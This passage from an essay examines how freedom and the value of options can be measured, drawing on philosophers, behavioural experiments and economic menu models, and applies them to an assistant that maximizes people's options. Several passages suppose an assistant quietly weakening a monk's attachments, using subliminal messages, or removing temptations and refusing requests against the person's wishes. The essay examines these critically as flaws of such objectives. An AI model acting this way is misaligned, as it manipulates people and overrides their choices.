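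Ignorance limits the count in a similar way. Scoring the winning goal might also be a footballer's only action at the moment an asteroid hits a distant star, but the player has no idea how to time an action that way on purpose. Garnett also imagines a prisoner who can press any digits on the cell's combination lock but doesn't know the right ones. Since Carter treats pressing the right digits and opening the lock as the same freedom, he must either say that the prisoner is free to open the lock or deny that the prisoner is free to press those digits. If ignorance is an obstacle, the prisoner is free to press the digits but not to open the lock.

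Defenders of negative liberty, who hold that only other people can make us unfree, may reply that Garnett's method counts abilities rather than liberties. Kristján Kristjánsson argues that calling every obstacle a constraint on freedom erases a useful distinction, as calling bicycles "cars" would. Garnett answers that man-made obstacles are one type of obstacle, so his usage is more like applying "car" to both sports cars and family cars. Stanley Benn argues that we talk about freedom to complain and demand justifications, which makes sense only if somebody could have acted differently. Garnett accepts that the concept has this role but sees no reason to think it is the only one.

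An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute, because someone who can't get upstairs misses the rehearsal whether or not anybody is to blame. Garnett's way of limiting the count matters more, but it solves only part of the problem. Suppose the television's volume knob turns smoothly. A viewer who can reliably set it to any of ten positions has 50 combinations of channel and volume. A viewer with a steadier hand who can set it to 40 has 200 combinations, or 2 more bits. Each count is finite and fits the viewer's abilities, but it still includes differences that may not matter to either viewer on any theory of well-being.

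### Degrees of access

Most of these accounts treat an option as either available or not. Cote instead gives each option an accessibility between 0 and 1, the chance that the person would succeed in taking it if they intended to. Poverty, lack of skill and isolation can lower this chance, but Cote is mainly interested in weakness of will.

In his central example, Willy and Regina can each spend the evening on job applications, logic problems or an essay, or go out drinking with friends. Both would love to go out, and both have resolved to work. Regina nearly always does what she has resolved to do, and Willy hardly ever does. A plain count gives them four options each. Cote adds up the accessibilities, so Regina scores 4 if all her options are fully accessible. If Willy's three kinds of work have an accessibility of 0.3 each, he scores 1.9. (Removing the pub might even raise his score, by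 making the work more accessible.)

Unlike Carter's expected number of options, Cote's score depends on your chance of succeeding if you intend to take an option. Cote imagines an enemy who reads your mind and blocks whatever you decide to do. At any moment most of your options are unblocked, because you don't intend to take them, so Carter's number is high. Cote's score is close to zero because the enemy would block any option you decided to take.

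*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on the published version of this work, points out that accessibility has to be specific to each person, which lets the measure reflect differences in wealth as well as willpower. It also notes the surprising consequence that one fully accessible option can outrank several uncertain ones. Willy would be freer with only the pub (1) than with only his three kinds of work (0.9).

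One of the three objections Cote answers is that weakness of will is a fact about Willy's psychology, not a barrier that anyone has put in his way. Cote replies that other people can exploit such weaknesses, for instance by waving cocaine in front of an addict. The line between internal and external obstacles is also hard to draw, since we could say that someone is stuck in a pit because it is too deep or because they can't jump high enough.

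Another objection is that Willy's options are as accessible as Regina's but worse, because he has to struggle to work. Cote replies that some people value the struggle. Willy might prefer his evenings of struggle to Regina's easy ones, but he would still be more likely to fail.

A critic could also say that Willy has a limited supply of willpower, which rules out some sequences of evenings and leaves the rest fully available. This assumes that willpower is a resource people use up, but a rival theory in psychology treats it as a skill in redirecting attention. If the critic says instead that Willy is free only to *try* to work, Cote answers that nobody is certain to succeed, so we would all be free only to try. Being free to try also rules out very little, since anyone can try to fly to a moon of Jupiter.

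### Reach in a model of behaviour

An AI system can't test whether a person would succeed at everything they might attempt, so it needs a model of how the person behaves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids building an explicit model by using effective empowerment, which the assistant can estimate from the person's current behaviour. But behaviour doesn't show why someone doesn't take an option. Suppose two people stay at home every evening instead of going to choir, one because of the stairs and the other because they hate singing. Both have an effective empowerment of zero. Installing a lift would leave both scores at zero until somebody used it, so an assistant that learns by trial and error would detect no benefit unless the first person happened to try the choir again.

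Heitzig and Potham's power measure can distinguish these two people because it models what each would do if pursuing a given goal. In the model they suggest, people sometimes act out of habit and otherwise choose deliberately but imperfectly. People may also choose more carefully in some situations than in others, which gives the robot a reason to steer them towards situations where they choose well.

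Imperfect choice limits how many options the robot should offer. Suppose someone wants exactly one of k options and picks it with probability

p = e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

where b measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If b is 2, the right option is about 7.4 times as likely as any particular wrong one. The person picks correctly 88% of the time from two options, 60% from six and 28% from twenty.

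Each of the k possible goals has the same chance of success, so the person's power is log₂(k × p^z), where z is the reliability exponent. A larger menu raises k but lowers p. The two effects balance when

k ≈ (e^b − 1)/(z − 1)

With b = 2 and z = 2, this gives (7.39 − 1)/1, or about 6.4. Six options give 1.09 bits of power, and seven give almost the same. Twenty options give 0.65 bits, about as much as two, and with more than 40 the person has less power than with a single option.

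This limit depends on z as well as on human error. If z were 1, each extra option would still raise the score, though by less and less. If z were 1.5, the best number of options would be about 13. The designer's choice of how heavily to penalize unreliability therefore partly determines how many options are too many. The calculation also counts every wrong choice as a complete failure. But for a hedonist, accidentally choosing a different, equally funny comedy makes no difference, while choosing the wrong medicine could be a disaster.

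### Rescoring the evenings

Suppose the remote control works 95% of the time, whichever channel the person wants, and that they would reach the choir 10% of the time and finish the stool they set out to make at the workshop 50% of the time. A lift to the choir would raise the first of these last two chances to 90%, and lessons would raise the second to 90%. Ignoring delay, Heitzig and Potham's measure with z = 2 adds up the squares of the person's chances and then takes the logarithm.

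| | Options | Sum of chances (Cote) | Sum of squared chances (Heitzig and Potham) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening A | 5 | 4.75 | 4.51 |
| Evening B | 2 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Evening B with a lift and lessons | 2 | 1.80 | 1.62 |

A plain count doesn't reflect the benefit of the lift and the lessons, but the other two measures clearly do. Evening B still scores below the television on both, because the number of channels still matters. If all seven options were open on the same night, the squared chances would add up to 4.77. The lift and lessons would raise this to 6.13, but two more television channels would raise it to 6.58, so an assistant that could make only one of these improvements would add the channels.

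Squaring also affects which obstacles an assistant would tackle first. Raising a chance from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.32 to the total, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.08. On Cote's measure, both improvements add 0.2. Heitzig and Potham want this preference for reliability, and it makes sense for someone who needs to plan. But it favours help with things a person can nearly do already, and people with severe disabilities may most want help with things they can hardly do at all. Nussbaum's thresholds could reverse this priority, since someone who can almost never get to a place where they would have company may fall below the minimum for affiliation.

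### Unable or unwilling?

The chances in the table depend on what counts as trying and what counts as success. The workshop has a chance of 0.5 because success means finishing a stool. If success meant spending an evening among people who make things, the chance might be 0.95. A hedonist would ask instead how likely the person is to enjoy the evening, which they may do without finishing a stool.

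What counts as trying is harder to settle. Carter rejects a proposal like Cote's, arguing that we can tell an internal obstacle from an ordinary desire only by judging the purposes it hinders. Cote replies that his measure uses only intentions and probabilities. But intentions change. If a person resolves on Monday to go to the choir on Thursday, then decides on Thursday that an evening at home would be better, they fail by Monday's intention but do what they meant to do by Thursday's. Cote discusses Richard Holton's view that this is weakness of will if the person reconsidered too readily or irrationally, but applying that view requires judging which changes of mind are irrational. A desire theorist who gives priority to desires about one's whole life may side with Monday's intention. A hedonist will ask which evening would have been more pleasant.

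Some obstacles may be worth keeping. A robot could raise the person's chance of having a stool to 0.99 by building it for them. If the goal on the list is "have a stool", this increases the person's power more than lessons would, but if the goal is "make a stool", it doesn't increase their power at all. An objective-list theorist who values skill will choose the lessons, and a desire theorist has to find out which of the two the person wanted.

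Fears and habits raise a similar problem. Cote describes someone with severe depression who means to go to work but sometimes can't get out of bed. She would see the end of her depression as a liberation, and all three theories could agree. The case of shyness is less clear. If a shy person avoids the choir, an assistant could treat the shyness as one of the characteristics that London and Heidari hold fixed at the moment of choice, and look for a smaller choir. Or it could treat the shyness as a barrier, like the stairs, and try to reduce it.

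An assistant that maximizes accessibility has a reason to treat such things as barriers whenever it can change them. Cote welcomes a pension scheme that asked employees to commit their next pay rise to savings in advance. At the first company to use it, savings rose from 3.5% to 11.6%, and nobody lost an option. But he concedes that subliminal messages could also increase freedom on his measure if they strengthened people's resolve.

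Even if the monk decided to become a gardener, he might soon return to the monastery out of habit. An assistant could make gardening more accessible to him by quietly weakening his attachment to monastic life. A hedonist would approve if he ended up happier. A desire theorist who considers only his present desires would see no benefit to him. An objective-list theorist with autonomy on the list might want him to spend a month in a garden before deciding, but would object to the assistant changing his attachments without his knowledge.

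## Whether more options are better on every theory of well-being

Every way of measuring options has so far needed a view about which differences matter. A defender of an option-counting objective could limit the argument to cases where the assistant adds options and removes none, because no measure is needed there. Premise (1) would then say only that adding options lets a person do at least as well on every theory of well-being.

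### When a larger set is at least as good

The short proof of premise (1) took for granted that an option is worth the same whatever else is available. To drop that assumption, let v(x, S) be how well a person's life goes, on some theory, if they choose x from the set S, and let c(S) be what they in fact choose. If S contains everything in a smaller set T, two conditions guarantee that the person does at least as well with S:

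1. Best choice: the person chooses what the theory counts as best, so v(c(S), S) ≥ v(x, S) for every x in S.
2. No side effects: the added options do not lower the worth of what the person would have chosen without them, so v(c(T), S) ≥ v(c(T), T).

S still contains c(T), the option the person would have chosen from T, so the first condition gives v(c(S), S) ≥ v(c(T), S). The second condition gives v(c(T), S) ≥ v(c(T), T). Therefore v(c(S), S) ≥ v(c(T), T).

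Premise (1) is about what a person *can* do, so it requires only the second condition. An assistant meant to make someone's life go better must also meet the first. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a large enough gain from a better choice can outweigh a side effect.

An example that Cote uses for another purpose shows how the first condition can fail. Alice is equally likely to stay indoors with a book or go for a walk. The book gives her a welfare level of 2. The walk gives her 5 if she stays dry and 0 if she gets drenched, with equal probability, so it gives her 2.5 on average. Her expected level is therefore 2.25. Without the book she would always walk, and her expected level would be 2.5. The extra option makes her worse off on average because she takes it half the time, and it gives her less than the walk's average.

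The second condition can fail because choosing takes effort. Cote remarks that if you dream of being an astronaut and NASA offers you a job, you gain little from also being offered the chance to take over your uncle's second-hand car dealership. The extra offer does you some harm if you feel obliged to think it over carefully.

### Hedonism and the photograph you can still exchange

Permission to change one's mind is an extra option. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) tested how it affects people's enjoyment of what they chose. Gilbert and Ebert recruited 64 Harvard students for a photography course. Each took 12 photographs of things that mattered to them, printed two and gave one print away. The experimenter told some students they could swap the prints during the next few days, and told the others their choice was final.

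The main result comes from 25 students who rated how strongly they preferred one print to the other, before giving one away and again about three days later. The preference for the print they kept grew more among students whose choice was final than among those who could still swap. If the chance to swap made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time. The gap remained after eleven days, when the deadline for swapping had passed, though the evidence for it was slightly weaker. Another 30 students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they would feel.

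The experiment is close to a direct test of the second condition. Some students could only keep the print they had chosen, while others had the extra option of swapping it. The researchers left the only student who asked to swap out of the analysis. Everyone else kept their first choice, and those who had the option to swap liked their print less.

But the students knew whether their choice was final before they made it, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment that removed this problem, sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only after they chose whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Among the 29 who ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, those with a final choice moved their poster up, while those who could exchange theirs on average did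 not.

Gilbert and Ebert explain that people are good at finding the good side of what they cannot change. For example, someone who cannot return a tiny sports car enjoys feeling like an astronaut in a capsule, while someone who can still return it keeps noticing how cramped it is.

Later research mostly supports the finding. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) concludes that reversible decisions bring less satisfaction and more regret. An experiment in *Keeping one's options open* linked the regret to reduced working memory, perhaps because an open decision keeps taking up attention. Hafner, White and Handley, in *Spoilt for choice*, say only that reversible choices and large menus sometimes lower satisfaction. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found the effect when people chose on the basis of quality. The original samples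 were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction seems fairly well supported.

A hedonist therefore has reason to doubt premise (1) even as worded. Suppose an assistant holds a place at the carpentry workshop while the person is at the choir, in case they want to switch halfway. The person may enjoy the singing less than if the workshop were full. A defender could reply that the person can always rule out the switch themselves, but the students who made predictions would have seen no reason to do so. The hedonist doesn't have to oppose every chance to change one's mind. Gilbert and Ebert accept that such a chance may be worth having when people know little about what they are choosing and could make a dreadful mistake, and that people may enjoy simply knowing that they have it.

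### Paying to keep doors open

People also give things up to keep options they hardly use. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one. Every room paid about 3 cents per click on average. In one condition, the doors stayed available. In the other, a door shrank each time the player clicked elsewhere and disappeared after 15 such clicks in a row.

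Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.70 times when they could disappear. Both groups earned less than they would have with only one room, by 8% with permanent doors and 14% with disappearing ones.

Shin and Ariely do not treat this loss as proof of irrationality, because players had to explore to learn what the rooms paid. So they ran three more experiments:

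- They let some players practise and told others that the rooms had equal averages. Players still switched more when doors could disappear.
- They charged some players an extra 3 cents for each switch. With and without the charge, players switched 13.26 times on average when doors could disappear and 5.36 times when they could not.
- They let players reopen a vanished door, in one version free of charge. A door that anyone can reopen for nothing gives as much flexibility as a permanent one, yet players switched 10.38 times, compared with 6.06 for permanent doors.

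The last result suggests that players disliked seeing an option disappear more than they valued being able to use it.

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, repeated the basic result with 63 students in Germany, who switched 8.9 times when rooms could close and 5.5 times when they could not. But the researchers doubt that the behaviour is foolish in general. Students switched more when told that a room's payouts would fall with use, and less when told that payouts would rise. Keeping alternatives available makes sense if the current option may run out. Neth and colleagues report that in a variant by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), *When to Walk Away*, people gave up poor options more readily when the differences between options were easier to see.

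These games measured clicks and money, so they show less about pleasure than the photographs do, and some players may have enjoyed opening doors. But the games do show that people with more options may give up part of what they have to protect those options. An assistant that watches someone do this could easily conclude that the options are worth what the person gave up.

### Desire theory and the growth of wants

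Gilbert and Ebert also described both versions of the poster study to 89 other students and asked which they would rather take part in. About two-thirds chose the version that allowed exchanges. On a desire theory that counts actual desires, an assistant does these students some good by giving them what they asked for. A hedonist who trusts the results will think this harms them. On an informed-desire theory, the answer depends on whether they would still want the option to exchange after reading the study. Some might, for instance so they could ask a roommate's opinion.

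People can want options for other reasons too. Cote, following Scanlon, argues that some options have symbolic value because lacking them would mark someone as incompetent. An adult may want to choose their own bank account even if somebody else would choose better. A desire theorist can count satisfying this wish as a benefit in itself.

But new options can also create new desires. Someone who learns that orange wine exists may become less inclined to buy white. Suppose a person has ten desires and has satisfied six. An assistant then finds five new Thursday classes, and the person comes to want all five but can attend only one. Their satisfied desires rise from six to seven, and their frustrated desires rise from four to eight. The result depends on how the theory adds desires up:

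| | Number satisfied | Satisfied minus frustrated | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| Two more desires satisfied | 8 | 6 | 80% |
| Four frustrated desires fade | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Five new classes, one attended | 7 | −1 | 47% |

If only the number matters, the new classes are an improvement. On the other two versions, the person would have been better off not hearing about them. On those versions, an assistant could help just as much by getting the person to want less, but this would never raise the score on an objective that counts options.

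A desire theorist may not want to count every loss of a desire as a real change in what is good for someone. Adapted preferences are a good reason for caution, as with Bob, who came to prefer farming after a ban on medical schools. Cote cites the philosopher Richard Bradley's argument that a slim chance of winning a competition is no reason to think winning less valuable. So a theorist could disregard the loss of a desire that fades only because it is hard to satisfy. That addresses Bob's case, but not the four classes the person now wants and cannot attend.

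### Objective lists and options worth having

Of the items on objective lists, autonomy seems to support having more options most directly. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to use them and independence from coercion. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he has hardly any control over his life. Raz also imagined a woman on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Her choices matter enormously, but they must all serve her survival, so she can't pursue anything else.

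Adding more trivial choices would not help the man. He needs some options that shape his life over the long term and that differ from each other. Raz thought that choosing among hundreds of identical houses was not a real choice, unlike choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

The options also have to be worthwhile, because on Raz's view autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it in pursuit of the good. An assistant that gives someone a new way to cheat their friends adds nothing to the value of their autonomy, and if they take it they are worse off. Once a person has an adequate range of options, more may bring no benefit either. Raz's theory therefore supports giving people enough good options rather than as many options as possible, so an assistant following it has to know which options are good.

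A proposal from AI safety research has a similar structure. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that well-being requires agency, and that an AI which only follows people's intentions may reshape those intentions and leave people with less control over their future. They want AI systems to protect agency as a separate objective. Their basic formula for a person's agency at time t is

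F = Σ f(g)

where the sum runs over the goals available to the person, and f(g) reflects how much goal g would contribute to long-term well-being and how capable the person is of achieving it. A second formula allows a penalty when an action makes a goal less valuable or harder to reach, so that large gains on some goals need not excuse the complete loss of others.

The sum includes only goals that promote well-being, so worthless options don't inflate it as they do a plain count. A higher score is therefore much more likely to be good for the person. But whoever computes the sum needs a theory of well-being to decide which goals to include. Mitelut and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a working definition of well-being. Its list is widely accepted, but using it still means taking a position on what well-being consists of.

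Some objective goods also require people to give up options. Friendship takes time that could have gone to other people, and it rules out certain trades. Raz held that someone who would consider giving up a friend for enough money does not really have a friend. Skill and friendship are also like the rooms whose payouts rise with use. Neth and colleagues give learning a language and deepening social ties as examples, and point out that someone who divides their effort among many such options won't get very good results from any of them.

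Premise (1) holds at the start of such a life, because a young person with every option open can still choose one and stay with it. But later, an assistant that keeps trying to widen the person's options will count each year of a friendship as a loss if it closes off something else, as Myers and colleagues recognized in the case of a couple who have a child.

### Learning what one values

A stronger argument for extra options is that people often do not know what is good for them until they try it. Cote describes Elizabeth, a student who likes opera, has never seen a ballet, and can get a cheap ticket to either. She chooses the ballet, hates it, and has a worse evening than she would have had at the opera, but what she learns will help her with every similar choice. Cote calls this the diagnostic value of an option.

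Suppose Elizabeth has ten evenings, an opera is worth 5 to her, and a ballet is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. Ten operas are worth 50. If she tries ballet first, she can expect 4 from that evening. She will then spend the other nine on whichever she prefers, which gives her an average of 6.5 an evening, or 58.5 for the nine. The total is 62.5, so the option of ballet is worth 12.5 to her. If she has only one evening, she can expect 4 from ballet and 5 from opera, so the extra option gains her nothing.

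All three theories can accept this reasoning, with the numbers standing for pleasure, satisfied desire or the goods on the list. Cote adds that knowing one's own values is part of living well, not just a means to better choices. An objective-list theorist may agree, but a hedonist will value the knowledge only for the pleasure it leads to.

Some changes of taste don't count as learning. In Cote's example, someone gets drunk and develops a strong desire to ride a shopping cart off their parents' roof. The alcohol has changed what they want without teaching them anything. Elizabeth also shouldn't settle her opinion of ballet on the basis of a single bad performance.

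The argument supports offering people unfamiliar options and time to try them. It gives little support to adding a sixth television channel, because a regular viewer would learn almost nothing from it. The argument is also weaker for goods whose value takes a long time to discover, such as a thirty-year friendship, which nobody can sample the way Elizabeth can sample a ballet in an evening.

### Are there means to every plan of life?

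Premise (1) resembles a claim John Rawls made in his theory of justice in 1971. He wanted to compare people's shares of social benefits without ranking their plans of life, so he proposed comparing primary goods, which include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He thought a rational person would want more of these whatever else they wanted.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods serve some plans better than others. They are very useful to people who can carry out their plans as individuals, but less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members work together to develop higher human capacities. In the same year, Adina Schwartz described a socialist who finds the good life in meaningful labour and believes that wealth above a modest level would corrupt it, so more wealth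 would not help this person's plan and might ruin it.

Rawls had already pointed out that nobody has to accept a larger share, which is the same defence as saying that a person can always decline an option. This defence works for a gift that affects only the recipient, but it doesn't answer Nagel's worry about what happens when everyone else accepts. If assistants give all the neighbours better ways to spend an evening alone, a local choir may lose its members, and a person who loved singing with them can't bring it back by declining an assistant.

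Replying to his critics in 1975, Rawls relied more on an ideal of citizens as free people with an interest in forming and revising their aims. He accepted that some ways of life will do badly under fair institutions, but denied that this makes the institutions unfair. He later said explicitly that primary goods are what free and equal citizens need. This is a reasonable answer in a theory of justice, and a hedonist could accept it as a rule for dividing resources. But in giving it, Rawls gives up the claim that primary goods serve every plan equally well, and premise (1) depends on something close to that.

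### Do long-term goals converge on empowerment?

The forum essay that opposed detailed models of human values makes a stronger version of Rawls's original claim. It argues that health, money, knowledge and influence help with almost any distant goal. People's plans share more of their early steps the further ahead they plan, since a future novelist and a future engineer both need to stay alive and pay rent. People's values also change over time, so a small error in an AI's model of those values could grow. The essay concludes that an AI can serve people's unknown long-term goals by empowering people now.

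A critic replied that people often want to commit themselves at the expense of future options. Tourists board submarines that dive deep, and protesters have themselves tied to trees. Some people want to die, and an AI that maximized their empowerment would never let them. A small-scale conflict of this kind occurred when the copilot that Du and colleagues trained kept a spacecraft hovering while the pilot was trying to land.

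The essay's author accepts the implication about suicide and counts it in favour of the view. If a cosmic ray gave a contented man a tumour that made him suicidal, his earlier self would want an AI to prevent his suicide, and most people who want to die would choose to live if their suffering could be ended. This is a good answer wherever relief is possible, and all three theories can endorse it. It is less convincing for a dying patient whose pain nobody can relieve. A hedonist may think a shorter life better for this patient, a desire theorist will ask what the patient wants on reflection, and an objective-list theorist may see value in a few more weeks with family. An AI that maximizes empowerment would prolong the patient's life regardless, because a dead person has no options.

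Spending money raises the same issue. The essay's author concedes that an AI concerned only with empowerment would always rather save $100 than spend it on a good meal. One reply is that many such purchases exchange one kind of power for another, as when dinner with friends costs money but strengthens the friendships. An objective-list theorist would usually object that friendship is good in itself, not just as a kind of power. An expensive meal alone at home is an exception to the reply, and for such short-term pleasures the author would let the AI learn what people value.

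The AI then needs to know how far ahead to look. It hovers like the copilot if its horizon is too short, and hoards money if its horizon is too long. At 5% interest, $100 grows to about $700 in forty years, so spending it on a meal looks worse the longer the horizon, and the same will be true of next year's meal. Savings that nobody ever spends have no value to a hedonist. To decide when to stop saving, the AI has to compare the good the meal would do now with the good the money could do later, which requires a view about what is good for the person.

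## Wanting options kept open and wanting them closed

People sometimes want to keep an option because they don't know what they will want later. At other times they want to remove an option because they know they will be tempted by it and don't want to give in. Economists study both wishes by looking at choices between menus, which are sets of options people will later pick from. Someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning, for example, is choosing the menu they will order from at lunch.

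### Tastes that may change

A preference for flexibility means wanting an option set at least as much as any smaller set it contains. Barberà and colleagues explain that this makes sense even for someone who already has a favourite, because by the time they choose, their preferences may have reversed or the favourite may no longer be available. Koopmans (1962) took up the subject early in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, and Kreps (1979) proved the central result in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*.

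Kreps asked when we can explain someone's ranking of menus by their uncertainty about their own future tastes. If the number of options is finite, three conditions are enough:

1. The person can rank any two menus, and the ranking is transitive.
2. If S contains everything in T, then S ≽ T. This is the flexibility axiom.
3. If adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first doesn't improve that one either. Someone with soup and salad who gains nothing from a sandwich also gains nothing from it when there is cake as well.

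A ranking that meets these conditions always fits the formula

V(S) = Σ pᵢ × max uᵢ(S)

where the sum runs over the tastes the person might turn out to have, pᵢ is the probability of taste i, and max uᵢ(S) is the value of the best option in S under that taste. Suppose two tastes are equally likely. Under the first, a salad is worth 4 and a cake 1, and under the second the values are the other way round. Either meal alone is worth 2.5 on average. A menu with both is worth 4, because the person will get the right meal whichever taste they turn out to have. Arrow's measure of freedom has the same form, and Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, still gave mild support to this way of understanding freedom.

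The formula describes how the person ranks menus, but other numbers can produce the same ranking. Suppose a second person has a 0.8 probability of the first taste, which makes salad worth 2.5 and cake 0.625, and a 0.2 probability of the second, which makes salad worth 2.5 and cake 10. Each meal alone is still worth 2.5, and the pair is worth 4. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that models of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. An assistant that weights goals only by how likely they are would favour salad for the second person and be indifferent for the first, although both people rank the menus identically.

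In 2001, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended Kreps's result to menus of lotteries, where one lottery might give a 30% chance of cake and otherwise salad. A person's rankings of such menus reveal which tastes they expect to have, but not how likely each one is. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, identify the probabilities by combining people's choices between menus with their later choices from them. They also allow for people who completely overlook some of the tastes they will have. Such people undervalue flexibility, so an assistant could benefit them by keeping options they never asked it to keep. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could all accept this, as long as each can decide what the utility numbers measure.

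### A cake that nobody eats

A preference for commitment is the opposite wish, to have a smaller option set because the larger one contains a temptation. To allow for it, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without the flexibility axiom and assume a different one, set betweenness:

If S ≽ T, then S ≽ S ∪ T ≽ T.

If we pool a better menu with a worse one, the result ranks somewhere between them. For someone who cares only about the best item, the pooled menu is exactly as good as the better one. For someone who feels temptation it may be worse. Together with standard axioms about lotteries, set betweenness leads to the formula

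V(S) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where both maxima run over the options in S. Here u is the considered value of an option, meaning its value to the person when nothing else is on the menu, and v is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. If that is not the most tempting option, resisting the most tempting one has a cost, which is the difference between their v values.

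Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 1 and v = 3. Salad alone is worth 5 and cake alone is worth 1. With both on the menu, the person picks salad, because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 3. But the menu is worth only 5 − 3 = 2, because resisting the cake subtracts 3.

| Menu | Uncertain tastes (Kreps) | Temptation (Gul and Pesendorfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cake only | 2.5 | 1 |
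| Both | 4 | 2 |

If the cake's v were 5, the person would eat it, and the pair would be worth 1, the same as cake alone. Gul and Pesendorfer also describe a limiting case in which the person cannot resist and always takes the most tempting option.

Set betweenness implies that only the most tempting item matters, so ten cakes are no harder to resist than the most tempting one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up or vary at random, and *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that their axiom excludes plausible cases that may be important in practice. These criticisms concern how temptation works and don't dispute the claim that an option can harm someone who never takes it.

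That claim creates a problem for an assistant that learns by watching people, because someone who eats a salad at lunch looks the same to it whether or not the cake bothered them.

### Who asks for fewer options?

A researcher can detect the burden of resisting an option only by asking people about menus in advance. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, did this in a laboratory experiment that tempted participants to read a story during a tedious task. Participants first ranked menus with and without the story. A random mechanism then determined which menu they got, so some people who had asked not to have the story got it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as people who find self-control burdensome would. Virtually all of these participants resisted the story when it was available, as they had expected to.

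This is good evidence that some people want to remove options they don't expect to take, though most participants did not fit this pattern. In standard models of present bias, people overvalue immediate rewards but have no reason to remove such options. The rankings show what people wanted, but a hedonist would also want to know how much the story bothered them while they worked.

In the best-known field trial, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients a new savings account. The account locked their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to get the offer than in the control group.

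More savings may not mean a better life, since someone who has locked their money away cannot use it to fix a leaking roof. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) also gives reason to doubt that people choose their commitments well. In that trial, also in the Philippines, clients agreed to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of those who took the account defaulted and paid the penalty, and many of them were probably worse off for having signed up.

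Outside experiments, people seem to make little use of formal commitments. The lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* find "arguably not much" evidence of demand in the field. They list New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as informal examples, and note that behavioural economists created most of the formal schemes, such as the website Stickk, with 424,000 commitments. Perhaps few people need to bind themselves. But people may also underestimate their cravings while they are calm, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein believe, in which case low demand would be weak evidence that few people need commitments.

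### The flexibility axiom in the objective

An option-counting objective builds in the flexibility axiom, because a larger set always has at least as many members as a smaller set inside it. Empowerment also never falls when a new action leaves the others unchanged, because its maximum covers every way of mixing the person's actions, including those that never use the new one. Adding cake to a menu of salad alone raises the score from zero bits to 1 bit for both people, although the person with uncertain tastes gains 1.5 from the cake and the person with a craving loses 3. An assistant that maximized this score would offer cake to both.

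Heitzig and Potham's power measure is more flexible because it depends on how people behave when they pursue a goal. Suppose that with cake in the house, a person who tries to eat salad succeeds 60% of the time and can always get the cake if they want it. With an exponent of 2, the sum of squared chances is 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. With only salad in the house, the sum is 1, so even on this measure the cake is an improvement.

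Removing a temptation that the person can always reach lowers this sum by 1 and raises it by at most 1 for each goal that the temptation was undermining, so the sum can rise overall only if at least two goals benefit. This can happen with Cote's Willy, whose weak will makes work less accessible to him. If his three kinds of work each have a chance of 0.3 while the pub is open and 0.9 when it is closed, closing the pub raises the sum from 1.27 to 2.43. The robot would then have a reason to close the pub even if Willy had never asked. It would not remove a temptation that undermines only one resolution, even if the person begged it to.

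### Monday's request and Thursday's

Suppose that on Monday someone asks the household assistant to block the television on Thursday evening so that they will go to choir. On Thursday they are tired and ask for the television back.

A hedonist would treat both requests only as evidence about feelings, so Monday's resolution would have no authority of its own. On this view, the assistant should estimate how much the person would enjoy each activity, how unpleasant it would be to resist the television, and how annoying the block would be. The block might even help them enjoy the choir, since the students in the photograph experiment grew fonder of prints they could not exchange.

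A desire theorist has to decide which desire counts, and economic models differ on this. Strotz's 1955 paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* was an early treatment of people who bind their future selves. In models that follow Strotz, the person's preferences change, so the block helps Monday's self and frustrates Thursday's. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that removing an option can never be a clear gain in these models. In their own model, the person's preferences stay the same and the craving is a burden the person would rather avoid, so the block is a clear gain.

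For people who always give in to temptation, the two models predict the same behaviour. An assistant could record every choice such a person makes, both between menus and from them, and still not know whether the block is good for them or only for one of their selves. To judge that, the assistant would also need a view about whose desires matter.

Desires about one's whole life may favour Monday's request, but the earlier self isn't always the wiser one. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden imagines planning on a Friday to spend Saturday cleaning the patio and weeding. Saturday is warm and sunny, exactly as forecast, and he drives to the sea instead and eats crab sandwiches at a café. If he had asked an assistant on Friday to hide his car keys, few people would think it served him well by refusing to return them on Saturday.

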